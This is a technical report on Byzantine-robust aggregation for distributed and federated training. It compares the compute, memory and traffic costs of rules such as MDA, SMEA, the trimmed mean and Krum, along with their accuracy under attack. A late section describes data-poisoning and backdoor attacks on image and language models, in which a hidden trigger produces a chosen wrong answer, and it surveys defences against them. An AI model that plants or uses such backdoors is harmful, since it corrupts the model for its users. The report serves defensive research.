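ByzFL, a 2025 library by González and colleagues, would allow a more direct comparison. It includes MDA, SMEA and CAF alongside the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Multi-Krum, so a researcher could time all of them on the same vectors and hardware. It accepts both PyTorch and NumPy data. Its benchmark tool reports accuracy and training loss but not running times.

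Its published example also uses a small pool of ten honest workers and up to two Byzantine ones. Choosing ten workers out of twelve gives only 66 candidate groups, so timing MDA or SMEA at that size wouldn't show their exponential growth.

Testing a rule under attack can take much more computation than using it in training. At each step, ByzFL's optimized attacks try a range of strengths and choose the one that moves the rule's output farthest from the honest average. Each strength requires another run of the rule, so an attack that tries 20 strengths leads to 21 runs per training step, including the final aggregation. With 35 workers and f = 8, full enumeration for MDA at a billion lookups per second would take nearly three minutes per step instead of 8 seconds.

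## Memory, communication and arithmetic at large scale

One machine could hold all the gradients in the benchmarks so far, but it often can't for a large language model. Suppose 64 workers train a model with 7 billion parameters and store each gradient entry in 2 bytes. One gradient takes 14 gigabytes, so a server that needs all 64 at once has to hold 896 gigabytes, more than eleven 80-gigabyte graphics cards can hold. A server that only averages can keep a running sum in 14 gigabytes. The one-vector-at-a-time version of the trimmed mean stores 2f + 1 numbers per coordinate, which comes to 350 gigabytes with f = 12.

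A running sum saves memory but not network traffic. The server still receives 896 gigabytes per step, which takes 72 seconds over a 100-gigabit connection, and then sends the result to 64 workers. Large training runs avoid this bottleneck with a ring all-reduce.

### How all-reduce combines gradients

*Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025) defines all-reduce as combining the vectors of all machines with one operator, usually addition, and giving every machine the result. In a ring of 64 workers it works like this:

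1. Each worker cuts its gradient into 64 chunks of 219 megabytes.
2. Each worker passes one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own version of that chunk and passes the sum on. After 63 moves, every worker holds the finished sum of one chunk. This stage is called reduce-scatter.
3. The workers pass the finished chunks around the ring until everyone has all 64, which takes another 63 moves. This stage is called all-gather.

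Each worker sends 126 chunks, or 27.6 gigabytes, which takes 2.2 seconds at 100 gigabits per second.

This works because a partial sum contains everything that later workers need. A partial median omits information they need. Suppose three workers hold 1, 5 and 6, and two more hold 2 and 3. The median of the first three is 5 and the median of all five is 3. If the first three hold 4, 5 and 6 instead, their median is still 5, but the overall median is 4. The overall median therefore can't be computed from the partial median and the other two values.

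All-reduce can also combine vectors by taking the minimum or maximum, as *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Workers can therefore compute a trimmed mean with f = 1 by subtracting the minimum and maximum from the sum in each coordinate, which takes three all-reduces instead of one. This method fails if a Byzantine worker sends an enormous number, because rounding then erases the honest values from the sum. Passing along the f smallest values, the f largest and the sum of the rest avoids the rounding problem and works for any f, but it multiplies the traffic by 2f + 1.

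Multi-Krum has no such shortcut based on its own partial selections. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* gives an example with six vectors and f = 1. Running Multi-Krum on all six selects three of them. Running it on the first five, then on the survivors plus the sixth, selects a different set of three.

In a ring, every worker also handles partial results that include other workers' gradients, so a Byzantine worker can overwrite a chunk as it passes through, whatever the operator.

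### Giving each machine a slice of the coordinates

The workers can compute a robust rule without a central server if each of them aggregates one slice of the coordinates. With 64 workers, a slice has about 109 million coordinates:

1. Every worker sends slice 1 of its gradient to worker 1, slice 2 to worker 2, and so on.
2. Each worker now has all 64 versions of its own slice and applies the rule to them.
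3. Each worker sends its finished slice to all the others.

Each worker sends 63 slices of 219 megabytes in step 1 and 63 more in step 3, a total of 27.6 gigabytes, which is the same as for the ring. The exchange in step 1 is a standard operation called all-to-all, which developers use to train models that route different tokens to different machines.

The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean give exactly the same result on slices as on whole vectors. They can also process a slice in small blocks, so they need little memory at any one time.

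Rules based on distances need one more exchange. Each worker computes the inner products between the 64 versions of its slice, and an ordinary all-reduce sums these partial tables into the full Gram matrix. The matrix has 2,080 distinct entries, so at 8 bytes per entry the all-reduce puts about 33 kilobytes on each link. Every worker can then decide which vectors to keep, or how to weight them, and average its own slice accordingly. This covers MDA, SMEA, Krum, CAF and the geometric median, because their choices depend only on the Gram matrix.

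| Arrangement for 64 workers | Memory for received gradients | Data received per step by the busiest machine |
|---|---|---|
| One server, running sum | 14 GB | 896 GB |
| One server, all vectors kept | 896 GB | 896 GB |
| Ring all-reduce, plain average | About 0.2 GB | 27.6 GB |
| Slices, coordinate-wise rule | Up to 14 GB, less in blocks | 27.6 GB |
| Slices, distance-based rule | 14 GB | 27.6 GB |

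The distance-based rules need the full 14 gigabytes because a worker can't discard any version of its slice until the Gram matrix is complete. This matters most in sharded training, where each machine permanently stores only part of the model. *ZipCCL* (2026) notes that such systems widely use reduce-scatter to combine gradients. These systems can process one layer at a time, freeing memory after each. A coordinate-wise rule can do the same, but a distance-based rule can't free the memory until it has processed the last layer.

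The traffic matches only if every worker has its own network connection. Suppose the 64 workers are graphics cards in eight machines, and the eight cards in each machine share one connection. A ring can run through all the cards in one machine before moving to the next, so it still sends 27.6 gigabytes out of each machine. With slices, the eight cards together send other machines 98 gigabytes of unaggregated data plus at least 12 gigabytes of results, which is four times as much as the ring sends. Links between machines are also slower. Avraham and colleagues put them at tens of gigabytes per second, compared with hundreds for links inside a machine. Treating each machine as a single worker avoids the extra traffic, but one faulty card then spoils the gradient of all eight.

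### Trusting or checking the slice holders

A Byzantine worker that aggregates a slice can ignore the rule and return any numbers. With a coordinate-wise rule, the damage in that step is limited to the slice's 109 million coordinates, although it can be arbitrarily large there. With a distance-based rule, the worker can also report false inner products, which go into the shared Gram matrix and can make the honest vectors look like outliers in every slice.

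*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) uses cryptographic hashes to limit this. A hash is a short value computed from data, and finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. In the paper's method, ButterflyClip, every worker publishes a hash of each of its slices before sending them. The receivers check the slices against the hashes, apply centered clipping, publish a hash of the result and send out the result. If some data doesn't match its hash, the protocol can eliminate a worker. With 64 workers and 32-byte hashes, the hashes of all the slices total only 131 kilobytes.

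Hashes prevent a worker from sending different results to different recipients, but a worker can still publish the correct hash of a wrong result, so the paper adds further verification procedures. ButterflyClip clips each slice separately. A worker can move each of the 64 slices by τ/n per pass, so it can move the whole vector by √64 · τ/n = 8τ/n unless the designers reduce τ.

In the system described in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus*, every machine collects every vector in full, rather than in slices, and runs Multi-Krum itself, so no machine has to trust an aggregator. In the 64-worker example, each machine would have to store 896 GB and receive 882 GB. The prototype had ten machines, three of them Byzantine.

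That system also had to deal with rounding. Computers can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order, and if two vectors have nearly equal scores, this can change which one Multi-Krum selects. The outputs then differ by an amount that does not shrink with the rounding error. The prototype uses integer arithmetic to prevent this. Workers that aggregate slices face the same risk if each adds up the partial tables itself, because two of them could select different vectors and the combined result would mix the two selections. They can avoid this by all using one copy of the finished Gram matrix and the same selection program.

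### Aggregation compared with computing the gradients

Let T be the number of tokens that all the workers together process in one step. Computing the gradients takes 6dT operations, using the earlier estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Avraham and colleagues report 3.08 × 10²² operations for training 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. That is about seven operations per parameter per token, which roughly agrees with the estimate.

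Measuring all the distances takes about n²d operations, so the ratio is

n²d / (6dT) = n² / (6T)

The model size d cancels, so distance-based rules don't take relatively more computation for a larger model. The table uses the batch size of Avraham and colleagues, 8.4 million tokens per step. The last column is for a model with 7 billion parameters, whose gradients take 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per step. It counts only one operation per group, which is an underestimate.

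| Workers n | Distances relative to gradients, work split into slices | Distances relative to gradients, one server as fast as one worker | Listing all groups for MDA relative to gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02% | 2% | 1,500 times (f = 20) |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 times | 10¹²² times (f = 100) |

With slices, each worker would use only about 2% as many operations on distances as on gradients, even with 1,000 workers. A single server would take 20 times as long to compute the distances as the workers take to compute the gradients, because it would do all the work that 1,000 machines could share. Sharing the work doesn't make full enumeration feasible, because each of 1,000 machines would still have 6.4 × 10¹³⁶ groups to check.

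Operation counts can also make enumeration look faster than it is. With 64 workers and f = 12, MDA has 3.3 × 10¹² groups, and reading every distance in every group takes 4.4 × 10¹⁵ lookups. That is about 1% of the number of operations needed to compute the gradients. But graphics cards are built for the large matrix multiplications that gradients need, while a processor core doing a billion lookups per second would take about 50 days to finish the lookups.

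Duplicating the gradient computations takes far more arithmetic than measuring distances between gradients. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) gives each part of the batch to several workers, takes a majority vote on each part and then applies the coordinate-wise median. The vote on a part is wrong only if most of the workers assigned to it are Byzantine. Computing every gradient three times would add 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per step for the 7-billion-parameter model, about 25,000 times as many as computing all the inner products between 64 gradients.

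### Giskard: a median from yes-or-no counts

Medians can't be combined in one pass, but counts can, and *Giskard* uses this to compute a coordinate-wise median. The participants start with a range that contains all the values and repeat the following steps for every coordinate:

1. Take the midpoint of the current range.
2. Each participant answers 1 if its own value is at or below the midpoint and 0 otherwise.
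3. Add up the answers. If more than half are 1, the median is in the lower half of the range. Otherwise it is in the upper half.

Each round halves the range. The answers are only bits, so a Byzantine participant can change each count by at most one.

The number of rounds must increase with the size of the model, because small rounding errors in billions of coordinates add up. If all entries lie between −1 and 1, ten rounds locate each median to within a range of about 0.002. For 7 billion parameters, *Giskard*'s error bound then allows a total rounding error of up to 116. Gradients in language-model training are much shorter than this, because developers usually scale down any gradient longer than 1. With 24 rounds, the bound allows a total rounding error of less than 0.01.

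Without privacy protection, the workers could sum the counts with an ordinary all-reduce. With 64 workers, each count fits in one byte, so 24 rounds would put about 330 gigabytes on each link, twelve times as much as a plain average would. Aggregating by slices gives the exact median with much less traffic.

*Giskard* uses more resources because it also hides every participant's values. It uses secret sharing, which splits each answer into random-looking pieces that reveal nothing unless enough of them are combined. Small committees hold the pieces, check that every answer is 0 or 1, and pass the totals up a tree of further committees. The top committee adds random noise so that the published counts reveal little about any one participant. The protocol requires f to be less than a quarter of n.

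For ten rounds with 10% Byzantine participants, *Giskard* estimates that the busiest participant sends and receives 392 gigabytes with 1,000 participants, and 1.99 terabytes with a million. Both estimates are for the median of a single number. The paper's formula makes the traffic proportional to the number of parameters, so with 1,000 participants and a model of only 1,000 parameters, the busiest participant would send and receive about 392 terabytes in each training step. The estimates come from counting the messages in an implementation of the protocol's components. The accuracy experiments ran the median without secret sharing, so they don't show that the full protocol can train a model.

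The paper also considers other rules for this design, but rejects SMEA because of its search over C(n, f) groups, and CAF because repeatedly finding the direction of greatest variance is too resource-intensive on secret-shared data.

### Language models trained on strangers' machines

Several recent projects have trained language models over the internet on computers with many different owners. The published descriptions of the runs below include no use of the median, trimmed mean, Krum or subset search.

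| Run | Parameters | Participants | How the run combines updates | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved, up to 14 machines | All-reduce | Approval |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Open, up to 20 contributions per round | Plain average | Scoring and length scaling |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | Open, about 60 at a time | Weighted average | Software checks, operator-run aggregators |

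According to Lidin and colleagues, who trained Covenant-72B, the Psyche Consilience run also accepts only approved participants. It is training a model with 40 billion parameters.

Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B on their Agora system over 40 days in May and June 2026, with 330 contributor machines joining and leaving. The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Its throughput per unit of computing power was 63% of a conventional cluster's. Sending full gradients at every step would have been much too slow, since the 27.6 gigabytes in the 64-worker example would take 18 minutes to transfer over a 200-megabit home connection. Agora instead divides the model into seven consecutive stages. Each worker updates its own copy of one stage, and every 20 steps the workers on the same stage average 5% of its weights.

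Agora already divides these weights into slices, but only the operator's machines aggregate them. The stated reason is reliability, because a contributor that disconnected would leave its slice without an average. Using only the operator's machines also prevents contributors from falsifying the aggregation, but they can still send bad weights. The average gives more influence to workers that report processing more data. Agora's main defence is to check that each new participant runs an unmodified copy of the software, but this check can't detect a faulty chip that returns plausible but wrong numbers.

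A coordinate-wise median would require few changes to this system. The aggregating machines receive the weights in 2-megabyte chunks, so with 16 workers on a stage they would need to hold only 32 megabytes to take the median of one chunk. The median would give every worker the same influence, however much data it had processed, unless the designers used a weighted version.

In Covenant-72B, each participant trains for 20 minutes and then uploads a compressed update. A validator measures how much the update lowers the loss on small batches of data. It also compares the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data, which helps expose participants who copy someone else's work. On average, 24.4 participants were active and the validator accepted 16.9 of them.

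Scoring takes more arithmetic than a distance-based rule would. Running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter per token, and the validator has to do this before and after applying a contribution. Measuring all the distances between 20 uncompressed updates takes as many operations as scoring one contribution on 100 tokens.

Robust aggregation would need no extra communication either, because every participant already downloads all the accepted updates separately. Even subset search would be feasible, because 20 updates form at most 167,960 groups for any f below n/2. An MDA search would need about nine million lookups, which take roughly ten milliseconds.

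Compression limits which rules would work. Each update contains only the 64 largest entries out of every 4,096, with the rest set to zero. If participants chose their entries independently, on average fewer than one in 20 would send a value for any given coordinate. The coordinate-wise median would then be zero almost everywhere, and training would hardly progress. MDA, SMEA and Multi-Krum average whole updates, so they would keep the entries that the selected participants sent.

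## Accuracy in training under attack

A tighter error bound is useful only if it leads to a more accurate model. In the two sets of experiments described here that include exact subset search, it produced models about as accurate as those trained with rules that need no search. Comparing all pairs of vectors raised accuracy considerably in some tests, especially when the workers had very different data. Most of these experiments used small models and no more than a few dozen workers.

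### Exact subset search with few workers

The 2022 paper that proved MDA's error bound also compared the rule in training with the trimmed mean, coordinate-wise median, geometric median, Krum and mean around median. One task was to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with 15 workers and f between 1 and 7. Another was to classify small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, with 25 workers and f = 5 or 11. All honest workers drew from the same data. The Byzantine workers used four attacks, including training on wrong labels and reversing their gradients.

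The experiments included MDA only where the search was manageable. The search covers 3,003 groups for 15 workers with f = 5, but about 4.5 million for 25 workers with f = 11.

With five Byzantine workers and heavy momentum, all six rules reached about the same accuracy as plain averaging did without an attack. The error bounds suggest a larger difference between the rules. For 15 workers and f = 5, by the earlier bound for training with momentum, the trimmed mean needs about six times as many steps as MDA, and the median eight times as many. The accuracies after 800 steps on MNIST showed no such gap, although rules with similar final accuracies can still differ in how fast they reach them.

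Momentum mattered more than the choice among these rules. Without it, some attacks damaged training even when the server used a robust rule. With momentum, each worker sends a running average of its gradients, which gives weight β to the previous average and 1 − β to the new gradient. If the noise in successive gradients is independent, this eventually divides the noise variance by (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 199 for β = 0.99. Honest vectors that differ only through noise then lie about 14 times closer together, so Byzantine vectors must lie much closer to them to be mistaken for honest ones. The server does no extra work, and each worker stores only one more vector.

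With seven of 15 workers Byzantine (f = 7), good results needed β = 0.999 and more training steps. The trimmed mean and the median are identical in that setting, so the results can't be used to compare them. Centered clipping was less consistent. With β = 0.99 it did badly when Byzantine workers trained on wrong labels, but with β = 0.9 it did well against all four attacks.

In the paper that introduced SMEA, Allouah and colleagues tested the rule on a much smaller problem. They trained a model with 69 parameters on a phishing-detection dataset. Three of the seven workers were Byzantine, so the server had only 35 groups to check. The honest workers added random noise to their gradients to protect their data. Under four attacks, SMEA reached an accuracy of around 80% with low or moderate noise and around 75% with the most noise, or slightly less under one attack. Spectral filtering gave similar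 results. The experiment didn't include the trimmed mean, the median or the geometric median.

SMEA's proven advantage over the trimmed mean should be greatest when noise spreads evenly over all directions, as privacy noise does. But the advantage could only be small here, because four honest vectors span at most three dimensions after centring. For seven workers and f = 3, SMEA's κ_w is 48, which allows an error of nearly seven standard deviations, so the guarantee is too weak to explain why training went well.

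### Clustering with a vote

Yi and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 35 workers, of which 3, 7 or 14 were Byzantine. The workers trained a small image model for 1,500 rounds on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. FEMNIST has 62 classes, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 2%. Yi and colleagues tested six attacks and averaged each result over five runs.

Their main method combines CenterwO or MeanwO, the approximations to subset search that look for a tight group around one received vector, with a vote among the workers:

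1. The server computes two possible updates. One is the average of a tight group of n − f vectors. For the other, the server finds a tight group of only f vectors, removes it and averages the rest.
2. The server sends both resulting models to every worker.
3. Each worker tests the two models on a new batch of data and votes for the one with the lower loss.
4. The server keeps the model with more votes.

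The second update is meant to counter attackers that send nearly identical vectors, which form their own tight group. The server offers at most two models because, with more, honest workers might split their votes among several good ones and let the Byzantine workers decide the result.

The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across the attacks, in percent. Each cell gives the results for 3, 7 and 14 Byzantine workers. The uneven-data column covers a seventh attack, which the attacker adjusts to the server's rule.

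| Method | Even data | Very uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| CenterwO with voting | 76 / 73 / 62 | 78 / 69 / 30 |
| MeanwO with voting | 76 / 75 / 61 | 82 / 72 / 35 |
| Centered clipping | 60 / 49 / 20 | 43 / 25 / 12 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 32 / 5 / 2 | 11 / 1 / 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 23 / 2 / 2 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Geometric median, one pass | 19 / 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Krum | 5 / 5 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
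| Plain average | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The methods with voting are much more accurate than the other rules, but those rules were tested without voting, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better aggregation. Yi and colleagues also tested CenterwO and MeanwO without voting, for seven Byzantine workers and even data. The next table averages their results over the six attacks.

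| Method | Lowest accuracy | Average over six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MeanwO with voting | 75% | 78% |
| CenterwO with voting | 73% | 78% |
| Centered clipping | 49% | 61% |
| CenterwO alone | 12% | 62% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 5% | 46% |
| Geometric median, one pass | 5% | 60% |
| Krum | 5% | 39% |
| Trimmed mean | 2% | 36% |
| MeanwO alone | 1% | 61% |
| Plain average | 0% | 58% |

Without the vote and the second candidate, MeanwO's lowest accuracy falls from 75% to 1%. The 1% result comes from a single attack, designed to reverse the plain average. If that attack were excluded, the lowest accuracy would be 57% for MeanwO, 54% for CenterwO and 10% for the trimmed mean.

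The averages partly support the argument that the trimmed mean discards useful information. MeanwO alone has the same proven bounds as the trimmed mean but was more accurate under five of the six attacks, and its average accuracy was 25 points higher. However, the distance calculations improved accuracy very little over one pass of the geometric median, which takes only O(nd) operations.

More surprisingly, plain averaging has a higher average accuracy than the median and the trimmed mean. When Byzantine workers sent random vectors of ordinary length, plain averaging reached 80% and the trimmed mean 56%. A likely reason is that each worker used only three images per step. Momentum with β = 0.99 smooths the noise about as much as a batch 199 times as large would, which here means about 600 images, or ten per class. The MNIST experiments with MDA used 25 images per step, which corresponds to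 about 5,000 images, or 500 per class. The honest vectors on FEMNIST were probably still far apart, and taking a middle value in each coordinate distorts the average most when the vectors are far apart.

The settings of two of the faster rules also affect the comparison. The geometric median was computed with one pass of Weiszfeld's algorithm, whereas Pillutla and colleagues used three. In the earlier example of a server that starts from the plain average, one pass with 14 Byzantine workers out of 35 moves the estimate only from 40% to 31% of the way to the Byzantine vector. More passes might not have helped on FEMNIST, though, because if honest vectors are very noisy, identical Byzantine vectors can lie closer to the centre than the honest ones, and every pass then gives them more weight.

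Centered clipping started from zero in every round instead of from the previous aggregate, so it only limited the length of each vector. Its lowest accuracy was still higher than that of any other method without a vote.

The vote becomes less reliable when many workers are Byzantine. In the experiments, the Byzantine workers voted for the model with the higher loss. With 14 of them, the better model needs 18 votes from 21 honest workers, so four mistaken honest votes are enough to elect the worse one. With seven Byzantine workers, it takes 11 mistaken votes. Honest workers should make more mistakes when their data differ, which may help explain why accuracy fell to 30% and 35% in the hardest setting. Accuracy there also varied between runs, with standard deviations of more than 20 percentage points.

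The attacks may also have suited the two-phase method. In several of them, including the one adjusted to the server's rule, all Byzantine workers sent the same vector, and Yi and colleagues note that their method can easily filter out Byzantine vectors in the same place. None of the attacks deliberately spread the Byzantine vectors out to avoid being filtered, so the results may overstate how well the method would do against an attacker who knew about it.

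Voting also takes more computation than the table of rules shows. Computing a gradient takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes through the model, and each worker runs two extra forward passes to compare the candidates. If the voting batch is as large as the training batch, this adds about two-thirds to the worker's arithmetic. Each worker also downloads two models per round instead of one.

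In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, with seven Byzantine workers out of 35 and 300 training images per worker, the lowest accuracies were 46% and 47% for the two methods with voting and 29% for centered clipping. The other rules ended between 9% and 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

### Mixing when workers have different data

Nearest-neighbour mixing provides the clearest evidence that using pairwise distances can improve training. It averages each vector with its nearest neighbours before another rule aggregates the results. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues trained an image model on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and data split very unevenly among the workers. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98% accuracy. The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy across five attacks when used alone, after bucketing (averaging the vectors in random groups)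 and after mixing.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

Mixing raises the lowest accuracy of the median and the trimmed mean by more than 50 percentage points, but it increases the server's work from roughly O(nd) to O(n²d). It raises Krum's lowest accuracy by 60 points and adds less work, because Krum already computes the pairwise distances that mixing uses. Bucketing takes only O(nd) operations but helps these three rules less.

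For three of the four rules, mixing gave the best result under every attack. For the geometric median, it raised the lowest accuracy from 58% to 75% but lowered the accuracy under one attack from 92% to 81%. The geometric median was the best rule without mixing, although its proven κ for 17 workers and f = 4 is more than twice the trimmed mean's.

Once the server mixes the vectors, the choice of rule seems to matter much less. The four lowest accuracies are within nine percentage points of each other, and their standard deviations over five runs range from about 3 to 9 points. These experiments therefore don't establish that the trimmed mean is the best rule after mixing.

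The median and the trimmed mean give identical results with bucketing. Buckets of two reduce 17 vectors to nine, and with f = 4 the trimmed mean drops the four largest and four smallest of nine values, which leaves only the median.

Each of these figures is the highest test accuracy that a run reached at any of its 800 steps. A run that did well briefly and then collapsed would still have a high score, so final accuracy may have been lower than the figures in the table.

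Mixing also helped on CIFAR-10. With two Byzantine workers out of 17 and moderately uneven data, bucketing with the median or the geometric median stayed close to 10% accuracy under one attack, about what random guessing would give, while every rule that Allouah and colleagues combined with mixing did much better. When the Byzantine workers instead trained on wrong labels, all the combinations reached good accuracy, and mixing mainly made training faster.

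The main comparison does not include MDA or SMEA, although with four Byzantine workers out of 17 there are only 2,380 groups to search. It is therefore unclear whether exact search would have improved on the 70% to 79% accuracy that mixing achieved.

### Poisoning attacks and language models

A model can be damaged and still score well on ordinary test data. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker trains the model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a secret pattern appears in the input. *Fixing by Mixing* and the experiments by Yi and colleagues measure only accuracy on ordinary data, so they couldn't have detected a backdoor.

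*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* also measures how often an attacker gets the intended wrong answer. It tests RandEigen, its spectral filter, against ten poisoning attacks on image and language models. Some add a backdoor, some target particular inputs and others are meant to lower overall accuracy. The paper reports that RandEigen mitigated all of them and remained effective with 20% of the vectors corrupted, above the one-twelfth its proof allows. Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most 2%.

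One of the ten attacks targets deterministic filters, whose decisions an attacker can predict. RandEigen's random removals make prediction harder, so the result is more informative than a test against attacks designed for plain averaging. However, in the plots of several attacks in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, the poisoned gradients are much larger than the clean ones. A median or a limit on gradient length would also reduce their influence, so resisting these attacks isn't evidence that a server needs a filter with a stronger guarantee. The paper also acknowledges that an attack might reach its goal through small changes at each step, which a limit on the error of the average wouldn't necessarily stop.

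Tests on larger language models are recent. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 on the text-classification datasets AG News and Yahoo! Answers. Their defence trains a neural network to compare each participant's update with groups of other updates and with earlier versions of the model, and reduces the weight of updates that don't fit. They report 1.21% higher accuracy than existing defences and 13.34% lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

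This improvement is small compared with the differences in the image experiments, but the settings are too different for a direct comparison. The attackers kept their updates close to the current model to avoid detection, which also limited the harm they could do in one round. The defence is a learned model that doesn't use subset search, so its results can't be used to judge whether subset search would help language models.

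Fine-tuning could be a good setting for testing the rules that need more computation. In Li and colleagues' experiments, participants keep most of the language model fixed and train small added matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation. The server therefore compares vectors far shorter than the full model, and calculating all their pairwise distances takes correspondingly less work.

### Larger tests of exact search

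SMEA's main advantage is that it avoids the factor of up to √(n − f − 1) in the trimmed mean's error bound. This factor is 1.7 in the SMEA experiment with seven workers, but it would be 3.5 with 17 workers and f = 4, and 9.5 with 100 workers and f = 8. A test with 100 workers would therefore be more likely than one with few workers to show whether avoiding this factor affects accuracy.

Exact search is feasible at some of these sizes if the server avoids unnecessary work. The estimates below come from the methods described earlier in this report, not from published experiments, and leave out the time to compute distances or inner products:

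| Test | Work for the search | Approximate time per run |
|---|---|---|
| SMEA, 17 workers, f = 4, 800 steps | 9 billion operations | 10 seconds at a billion per second |
| MDA, 35 workers, f = 14, 1,500 steps | At most 250 million branches | 4 minutes at a million per second |
| MDA, 100 workers, f = 20, 1,500 steps | At most 21 billion branches | 6 hours at a million per second |

The SMEA estimate uses the Gram matrix, and the MDA estimates use the branching search. Researchers could therefore add SMEA to the mixing experiment and MDA to the 35-worker comparison without much extra computing time. SMEA with 100 workers and f = 8 would take much longer, because it would have to check about 186 billion groups at every step.
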